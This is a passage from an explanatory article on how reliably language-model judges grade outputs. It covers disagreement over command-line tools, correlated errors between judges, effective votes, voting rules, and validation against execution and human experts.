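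Something similar probably happens with commands. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* lists frequent partly correct answers among the difficulties of grading short command lines. A model with incomplete information about a tool is likely to produce more of these answers. The snapkeep command, for instance, has the right subcommand and age limit but the wrong flag, so even judges with complete information about the tool could give it different marks.

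If unwritten rules cause the disagreement, better guidance should reduce it even when the judges and the material stay the same. Gupta and Chandwani (2026) tested this in *LH-Bench* on 92 runs in which AI agents turned web designs into working code. Three judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2) rated each agent's working process from 1 to 5, first using eight rubrics written by a language model and then four written by experienced engineers. The engineers tied the scores to events that a judge could find in the record, such as the agent saving the design's colours and styles to a file before building the page from them.

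| Pair of judges | Weighted κ, model-written rubrics | Weighted κ, expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Almost all of the gain came from the two pairs that include Gemini, while agreement between Claude and GPT barely changed. Gemini had probably been applying the vaguer rubrics differently from the other two, and the expert rubrics were less open to interpretation.

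However, the experiment changed both the quality of the guidance and the number of rubrics, which fell from eight to four, so the engineers may have dropped topics on which the judges disagreed. Even among the expert rubrics, κ ranged from 0.34 for the structure of the page's components to 0.67 for whether the agent had checked its build, which is easier to observe. Although the judges agreed more closely with each other, κ between their process scores and a human expert's ratings was only 0.06 on individual runs.

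Rubrics had mixed effects in the tool-call study too. For one combination of judge and writing model, separate instructions for each criterion raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For another, they helped on easy and medium requests but lowered alignment by 0.8 points on hard ones.

A rubric for snapkeep could give no marks to an answer that uses a flag the program doesn't accept. This would settle the disagreement between two judges that both identify `--dry-run` as invalid but deduct different marks for it. It wouldn't correct a judge that treats the flag as valid, so rubrics and manuals address different causes of disagreement.

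### Ambiguous requests

In the tool-call study, "hard" mainly meant vague. The researchers reworded each request to give fewer numbers, argument names or hints about which functions to use, but kept the reference plan the same. The fall in alignment therefore reflects ambiguity at least as much as difficulty.

Some of the rewording may have changed which plan a request called for. Three language models checked every version of 198 requests, and all three agreed in only 77% of cases that the hard version still called for the original plan. In the remaining cases, a judge's marks that differed from the program's may have reflected a reasonable reading of the request.

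Requests to configure networks are also typically underspecified, even when experienced operators write them, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI systems that manage networks. Operators often leave out which of two overlapping rules takes priority. Suppose an operator asks for a configuration that blocks the guest network and lets the office printer through, but the printer is on the guest network. One judge passes a configuration that blocks the printer, and another fails it. Both judges interpret the configuration correctly, so a manual wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The survey recommends that the system ask the operator a few questions before writing the configuration.

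Differences in vocabulary between vendors make this worse. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) gives the example of Cisco's "sticky MAC"; other equipment has a similar feature under a different name. An operator who uses one vendor's term for another vendor's device may want the nearest equivalent, or may expect a detail that only the original feature has. This ambiguity could well be more common with obscure tools, since fewer people know their proper terms. In a count of splits between judges, it would look like the judges' ignorance of the tool, but the remedy is to rewrite the request.

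### Harder subjects

A study of mathematics shows how disagreement can vary by subject when one judge is consistently stricter than the other. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, had AI systems translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. Software can check whether a translation is valid Lean code, but not whether it states the same theorem as the textbook, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the theorems matched.

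The researchers' full system produced 358 translations that were valid code. GPT-5.2 passed 248 of them, and Gemini passed 291, including 242 of those 248. The judges disagreed on 55 translations, and Gemini alone passed 49 of these. The pattern was the same across the ten systems whose disagreements the researchers analysed by subject, where Gemini alone passed 300 translations and GPT-5.2 alone passed 26.

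These 326 splits were unevenly spread across the four subjects. Each subject had 100 theorems, and ten systems attempted each one, for 1,000 attempts per subject. The table also gives the average number of steps the full system needed per theorem, as a rough measure of difficulty.

| Subject | Splits in 1,000 attempts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 125 | 9.84 |
| Algebra | 82 | 9.83 |
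| Complex analysis | 61 | 6.88 |
| Topology | 58 | 9.20 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that harder subjects leave more borderline cases for the judges to interpret, and real analysis did have the lowest pass rate with the full system. But disagreement was only loosely related to difficulty. Algebra took as many steps as real analysis but produced a third fewer splits between judges, and topology took more steps than complex analysis but produced slightly fewer splits.

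The raw counts also depend on how many translations were valid code, because invalid ones failed automatically and could not split the judges. When GPT-5.2 translated the theorems without tools, about 105 translations were valid, and the judges split on 13 of them (12%). With the full system, they split on 55 of 358 (15%), which is about four times as many splits but a similar rate. To compare subjects or command-line tools fairly, we need to know how many items the judges graded.

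Judges could disagree more about obscure tools in the same way, without either one guessing, if those tools have more borderline commands. Guessing about unfamiliar flags could also produce one-sided splits if one judge tends to pass what it doesn't recognise and the other tends to fail it. The direction of the splits alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause, but checking whether they cluster on unfamiliar flags would help.

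### Rare human languages as an analogy

Language models are trained on far more English than Yorùbá, and far more Bash than snapkeep. Research on human languages can therefore suggest what happens when judges grade unfamiliar material. The analogy is limited because a judge can check whether a flag exists in a manual, but has no such reference for whether an answer in Yorùbá is good.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers and concludes that judges' reliability is "language-conditional rather than uniform". In one of these papers, judges agreed less with people when the judges scored answers directly, particularly in Bengali and Odia. In another, GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human opinions differed, especially in languages with less training data, which resembles a default guess of "pass". These results compare judges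 with people, so they provide little evidence of whether judges agree with one another. Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from only one model family.

Judges can stay consistent across languages if they don't have to read the unfamiliar ones. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three small judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then compared the original English with the result. On a sample of 300 comparisons, α was 0.82 among the judges and 0.69 among three professional linguists. The judges were more consistent than the linguists in all three groups of languages, from those with the most online text to those with the least.

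The judges' average score also matched the linguists' about equally well in each group, with correlations of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.78, even though the translations were much worse in the rarer languages. Burkert and colleagues attribute the steady agreement to the judges seeing only English. Their sampling will have helped too, because they took equal numbers of low-scoring and high-scoring translations from each group. A fair comparison of tools should also keep the mix of good and bad outputs the same.

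The nearest equivalent for commands is to show judges what a command did, as in the earlier Bash experiment, so that grading depends less on knowledge of its flags.

Models did much worse when they had to judge sentences in the languages themselves. Burkert and colleagues asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages contained errors, and most did little better than chance. The models erred more often by accepting bad sentences than by rejecting good ones. For example, three out of five models accepted "Thaimaaseen" as the Finnish for "to Thailand". Other Finnish words take that ending, but the correct form is "Thaimaahan". This is much like accepting `--dry-run` for a program that lacks it because other programs have it. Linguists had chosen sentences that fooled at least two of five test models, so error rates on ordinary text would be far lower.

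*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on code comments written in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese. The judges were inconsistent across languages and too critical overall, yet they missed important errors of language and meaning. Unfamiliar material may therefore make some judges too lenient and others too strict, depending on the task and the prompt. Two judges will agree less if they err in opposite directions, but if they err in the same direction they will agree more than their knowledge justifies.

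### Testing the claim directly

No published study appears to have tested the same judges on the same commands with different documentation. KaliBench gave a judge the manual for each security tool, but it used only one judge and made no comparison without the manuals.

To test directly whether judges disagree because they don't know the flags, researchers could have the same judges grade commands for common and obscure tools, with and without the manual. Half the commands in each group would be correct. If unfamiliar flags are the cause, the manual should raise agreement much more for the obscure tools. If it makes little difference to either group, harder tasks or ambiguous requests become more likely explanations. A third round with a reference command but no manual would show whether a single correct example is enough to raise agreement.

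Obscure tools may differ from common ones in what they do and in how people ask for them. Researchers could control for this by renaming a familiar tool, such as `find`, and all of its flags, writing a short manual for the renamed version, and having judges grade the same commands under the old and new names. A simple program could translate the new names back so that the commands can run. The requests, the faults and the share of good commands would stay the same, leaving the judges' familiarity with the names as the main difference.

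The new names would affect the results. If `-amin` became `--accessed-minutes`, a judge could guess its meaning correctly without having seen it before, but `-q7` would give it no clue. Testing both kinds of name would show how much judges rely on plausible-looking names. The researchers would also need to report how often each judge passes good and bad commands, because two judges that pass every command with an unfamiliar flag would agree perfectly.

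## When judges agree and are wrong

Suppose two judges grade commands as pass or fail, and each is right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 72.25% of the commands (0.85 × 0.85) and both are wrong on 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15). They agree on 74.5%, and 97% of the verdicts they agree on are right.

Suppose instead that the judges make some of the same errors, such as treating `-mmin` as a test of when a file was last read, and that both are wrong on 10% of the commands. Each judge is still wrong on 15% in total, so each is wrong alone on another 5%. They now agree on 90% of the commands, but only 89% of the verdicts they agree on are right.

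| Commands both judges get wrong | Agreement | Agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 100% |
| 2.25% (independent mistakes) | 74.5% | 97% |
| 5% | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 15% | 100% | 85% |

Each judge is 85% accurate in every row, so all the extra agreement comes from shared mistakes. In the last row, the second judge repeats the first one's verdicts and adds no information.

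Agreement can also be high because the judges are accurate. Two judges that are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes also agree on about 90% of commands, but 99.7% of the verdicts they agree on are right. Someone who sees agreement of about 90% can't tell from the verdicts alone whether one agreed verdict in nine is wrong or one in 360. κ is also nearly the same for both pairs. If half of the commands are good and the judges err equally often on good and bad ones, κ is 0.80 for the pair with shared mistakes and 0.81 for the accurate pair.

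### How often models share mistakes

Models share mistakes much more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the excess probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

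A judge can overrate a model that makes the same mistakes it does. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, they overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

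Both studies mainly measured mistakes in answering questions. In pass-or-fail grading, two judges that are both wrong always give the same verdict, so we need to know how often they are wrong on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The three judges were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

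If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. They agree on about 94% of the pairs, and about 5% of their agreed verdicts are wrong. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

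Wrong labels could account for some of this correlation. If the benchmark marks the wrong answer as better, accurate judges will all appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for a panel of weaker judges, but those judges made many mistakes of their own. For judges that match the labels 92% of the time, a 4% rate of wrong labels would produce a correlation of about 0.43 even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. This is a practical concern for commands because InterCode-Bash contains many faulty references.

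### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians can express the effect of shared mistakes as a number of *effective votes*. The calculation works like the earlier correction for near-duplicate commands. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority label from 100 people. On 1,000 items from the main dataset, ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

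The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Some of those mistakes may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of the people chose the same label. The judges included GPT-4o and other models that are now old, but the errors of the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested were even more correlated.

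Effective votes measure how much a panel's average error rate would vary from sample to sample. Hossain and colleagues point out that they don't measure the accuracy of a majority vote. Six leading models were worth 1.88 effective votes, and adding five much weaker ones raised this to 3.83 because the weak models made different mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, up from 90.0%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone were worth only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority vote was right on 93.3%.

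Shared mistakes also make small differences between systems look more certain than they are. If ten judges grade 100 items, they produce 1,000 votes, but about only 100 items. In one test, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 items. In 28% of the samples, they found a statistically significant difference when they counted every vote as separate evidence but not when they counted each item once.

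### What each voting rule does to mistakes

A panel needs a rule for turning its votes into one verdict. The rule determines what share of bad commands the panel passes (false passes) and what share of good ones it rejects (false rejections). In the next table, three judges are each right on 85% of good commands and 85% of bad ones. The "shared" columns assume that all three are wrong on the same 10% of each kind and make their other mistakes independently.

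| Rule | False passes, independent | False rejections, independent | False passes, shared | False rejections, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Majority decides | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Pass only if all three pass | 0.3% | 38.6% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| A person decides splits | 0.3% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority vote reduces both false passes and false rejections by more than half. Requiring every judge to pass a command nearly eliminates false passes but rejects over a third of the good commands. That might be acceptable for commands that delete files, since the user can ask for another command, but in a benchmark it would make the models' scores much too low.

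Sending split votes to a person gives the best results if the person is always right, as the table assumes. The person has to grade 38% of the commands when the judges' mistakes are independent, but only 14% when they are shared. With shared mistakes, all three judges grade 10% of the commands wrongly, so those commands never reach the person and no rule in the table can correct their grades.

Averaging combines the judges' scores instead of their votes. If the pass mark is 7 and three judges give a command 10, 6 and 6, the average is 7.3 and the command passes, although two of the judges would fail it. With the median, 6, it would fail. An average uses more of the information in the scores, but one very lenient or very strict judge can change the result.

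A majority vote reduces the influence of one unusually strict judge. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check statements in answers to questions about office documents. Gemini, the strictest of the three, disagreed with Claude on 22.1% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4's vote decided those cases.

If nearly every judge is too lenient, a majority vote will be too lenient as well. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. These judges date from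 2025 or earlier, and current models may catch more.

More elaborate rules have helped little so far. Kohli gave extra weight to the more accurate judges, which raised the panel's accuracy on the main dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among four voting rules using 100 labelled examples from each dataset. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose a plain majority every time.

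### When a panel beats a single judge

*SLR-Eval* and *AgentJudgeBench* seem to disagree about whether panels of judges help. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each grade every criterion three times, and the median of the nine verdicts is the final grade. Two people independently graded 852 of the criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the models'.

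| Comparison | Agreement with first person | Agreement with second person |
|---|---|---|
| The other person | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| A single judgment, on average | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Panel of nine judgments | 92.4% | 89.7% |

The panel agreed with each person 1.1 to 1.2 points more than a single judgment did, a difference of about ten criteria out of 852. It agreed with each person at least as much as the two people agreed with each other. On the 763 criteria where the two people agreed, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time.

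In *AgentJudgeBench*, the study of tool calls, Verma and colleagues combined the scores of six judges on the hard requests. Without a reference, the panel's alignment with the program used as the standard was 79.5%, compared with 79.8% for the best judge, GPT-5.4. With a reference, the panel again only matched the best judge, at 82.5%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the judges fail in the same ways. That is likely, though without a reference, the judges' shared tendency to give full marks by default would also produce such failures.

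The two results are compatible because *SLR-Eval* compares its panel with the average judgment, and Verma and colleagues compare theirs with the best judge. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes and are right 95%, 80% and 80% of the time. Their majority vote is right 94.4% of the time, far above their average of 85% but just below the best judge. Kohli's results fit this pattern. The best of the nine judges beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two datasets and trailed it by 0.2 on the third.

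A team needs a set of items with known answers to find the best judge or to test whether a panel is worth the extra cost. Without one, a panel is a reasonable precaution against picking a poor judge, but it doesn't need to be large. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested panels of two to five judges on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Two judges were enough to reduce bias, and going beyond three helped only slightly. Bias fell further when the judges differed in other settings as well as in the model used.

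### Checking judges against execution and people

The best way to validate a judge of commands is to run a sample of the commands and count the judge's false passes and false rejections separately. Accuracy alone can hide a serious weakness. If 95% of the commands work, a judge that passes all of them is 95% accurate but misses every failure.

These two error rates can also correct a judge's reported results. Let g be the true share of good commands, s the share of good commands that the judge passes, and f the share of bad commands that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate P is then:

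P = g × s + (1 − g) × f, so g = (P − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge passes 96% of good commands and 75% of bad ones, about as lenient as many of the judges in *Beyond Consensus*. If it passes 90% of a model's commands, the estimated share of the model's commands that work is only (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or 71%. When a judge separates good commands from bad ones this poorly, a small change in the pass rate changes the estimate a lot. A pass rate of 91% would raise it to 76%.

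Jain and colleagues fitted a version of this equation to all their judges and models together. With human labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, their largest error in estimating another model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The method assumes that s and f are the same for every writing model. They probably differ between tools, because rejecting an invented flag requires knowledge of the tool, so each group of tools needs its own estimates.

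When nobody can run the commands, experts have to provide the standard, and the judges' agreement with the experts can be compared with the experts' agreement with one another. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) checked judges of legal and financial answers against two experts on 101 tasks. The average κ with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while κ between the experts was 0.589. At least by this measure, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 could stand in for an expert about as well as another expert could.

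Judges can also agree with each other more than experts do without being better graders. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three leading models had an α of 0.77 on 15 Thai bar exam answers, while three human examiners had an α of 0.36. The difference came entirely from the five answers to one question, and on the other ten answers both groups had an α of 0.75.

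The official grading rules didn't specify what to do when a candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of 26 models tested, 22 scored close to the two lenient examiners, and none consistently gave the strict examiner's scores. This is only one question, but the same thing could happen with commands if a rubric doesn't cover a configuration that relies on a device's default setting. Several judges might all pass it, and their agreement would hide that experts disagree about the rule.

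### The trap of selecting disputed items

Researchers sometimes study how judges handle hard cases by looking separately at the items on which human graders disagreed. This selection makes almost any judge look better than people. Suppose two experts each grade 90% of commands correctly, a judge grades 80% correctly, and all three make mistakes independently. The experts disagree on 18% of the commands. Exactly one expert is right on each of those, so their average accuracy there is 50%. The judge is still right on 80% of them, so it appears to beat the experts by 30 points, although it is less accurate than either of them overall.

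*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in studies of software engineering. Three people rated how well short summaries described pieces of code. On the summaries they disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's α with their median rating was 0.41 for Python and 0.45 for Java, while α among the people was close to zero. The judge's apparent lead over the people was 0.43 in both languages.

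He and colleagues then treated one of the human raters as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human "judge" had an apparent lead of 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The selection alone can therefore produce a lead as large as the one GPT-4-turbo seemed to have.

A second problem is that studies often compare the judge with the median of several people but compare the people only with one another. A median is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier to match. On disputed ratings of how well commit messages explain a software change, GPT-4's α with the median was 0.63, while the α among the people was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the others, the human α rose to 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant.

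With the fairer comparison, the best judge from each original study scored below the human baseline overall on all three benchmarks, though for code readability the difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older judges. The ratings were matters of opinion, so these results don't show that current models are worse than people at deciding whether a command works.

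The safest way to catch mistakes that judges share is to draw the validation sample at random before looking at any votes. Checking only the commands on which judges split misses these mistakes, so the sample must include some commands with unanimous verdicts. If 100 randomly chosen commands that every judge passed all turn out to work, up to about 3% of all such commands could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Checking 300 without finding a fault lowers that limit to about 1%.

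### A procedure for a command-line benchmark

1. **Execute what can be executed.** Run each command in a fresh test environment and inspect the final state. Choose starting files that expose near misses, such as a file that someone read recently but last changed long ago. Use judges for the remaining commands, and show them any results that are available, since printed output helped GPT-4 accept far more correct Bash commands.

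2. **Validate a sample in each tool family.** Group tools that share a command language or a body of documentation. In each group, take a random sample that includes unanimous verdicts, and establish the right grades by execution or by having experts use the manual. If the sample contains few bad commands, add some with known faults and report them separately. Use this sample to settle the prompt, pass mark and voting rule, then keep them fixed. Estimate the final error rates on a second sample, because the chosen settings will look slightly too good on the first.

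3. **Report counts by family.** Publish the four counts for each pair of judges. Add each judge's false passes and false rejections, with the number of bad and good commands in the sample. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

4. **Keep every vote.** Store each judge's full reply with the model version, prompt and date, and record a failed reply as missing. A final verdict can hide a close decision, such as the two-to-one votes in the three-vendor network study. With the individual votes, other researchers can apply a different voting rule or remove a faulty judge without running the benchmark again.
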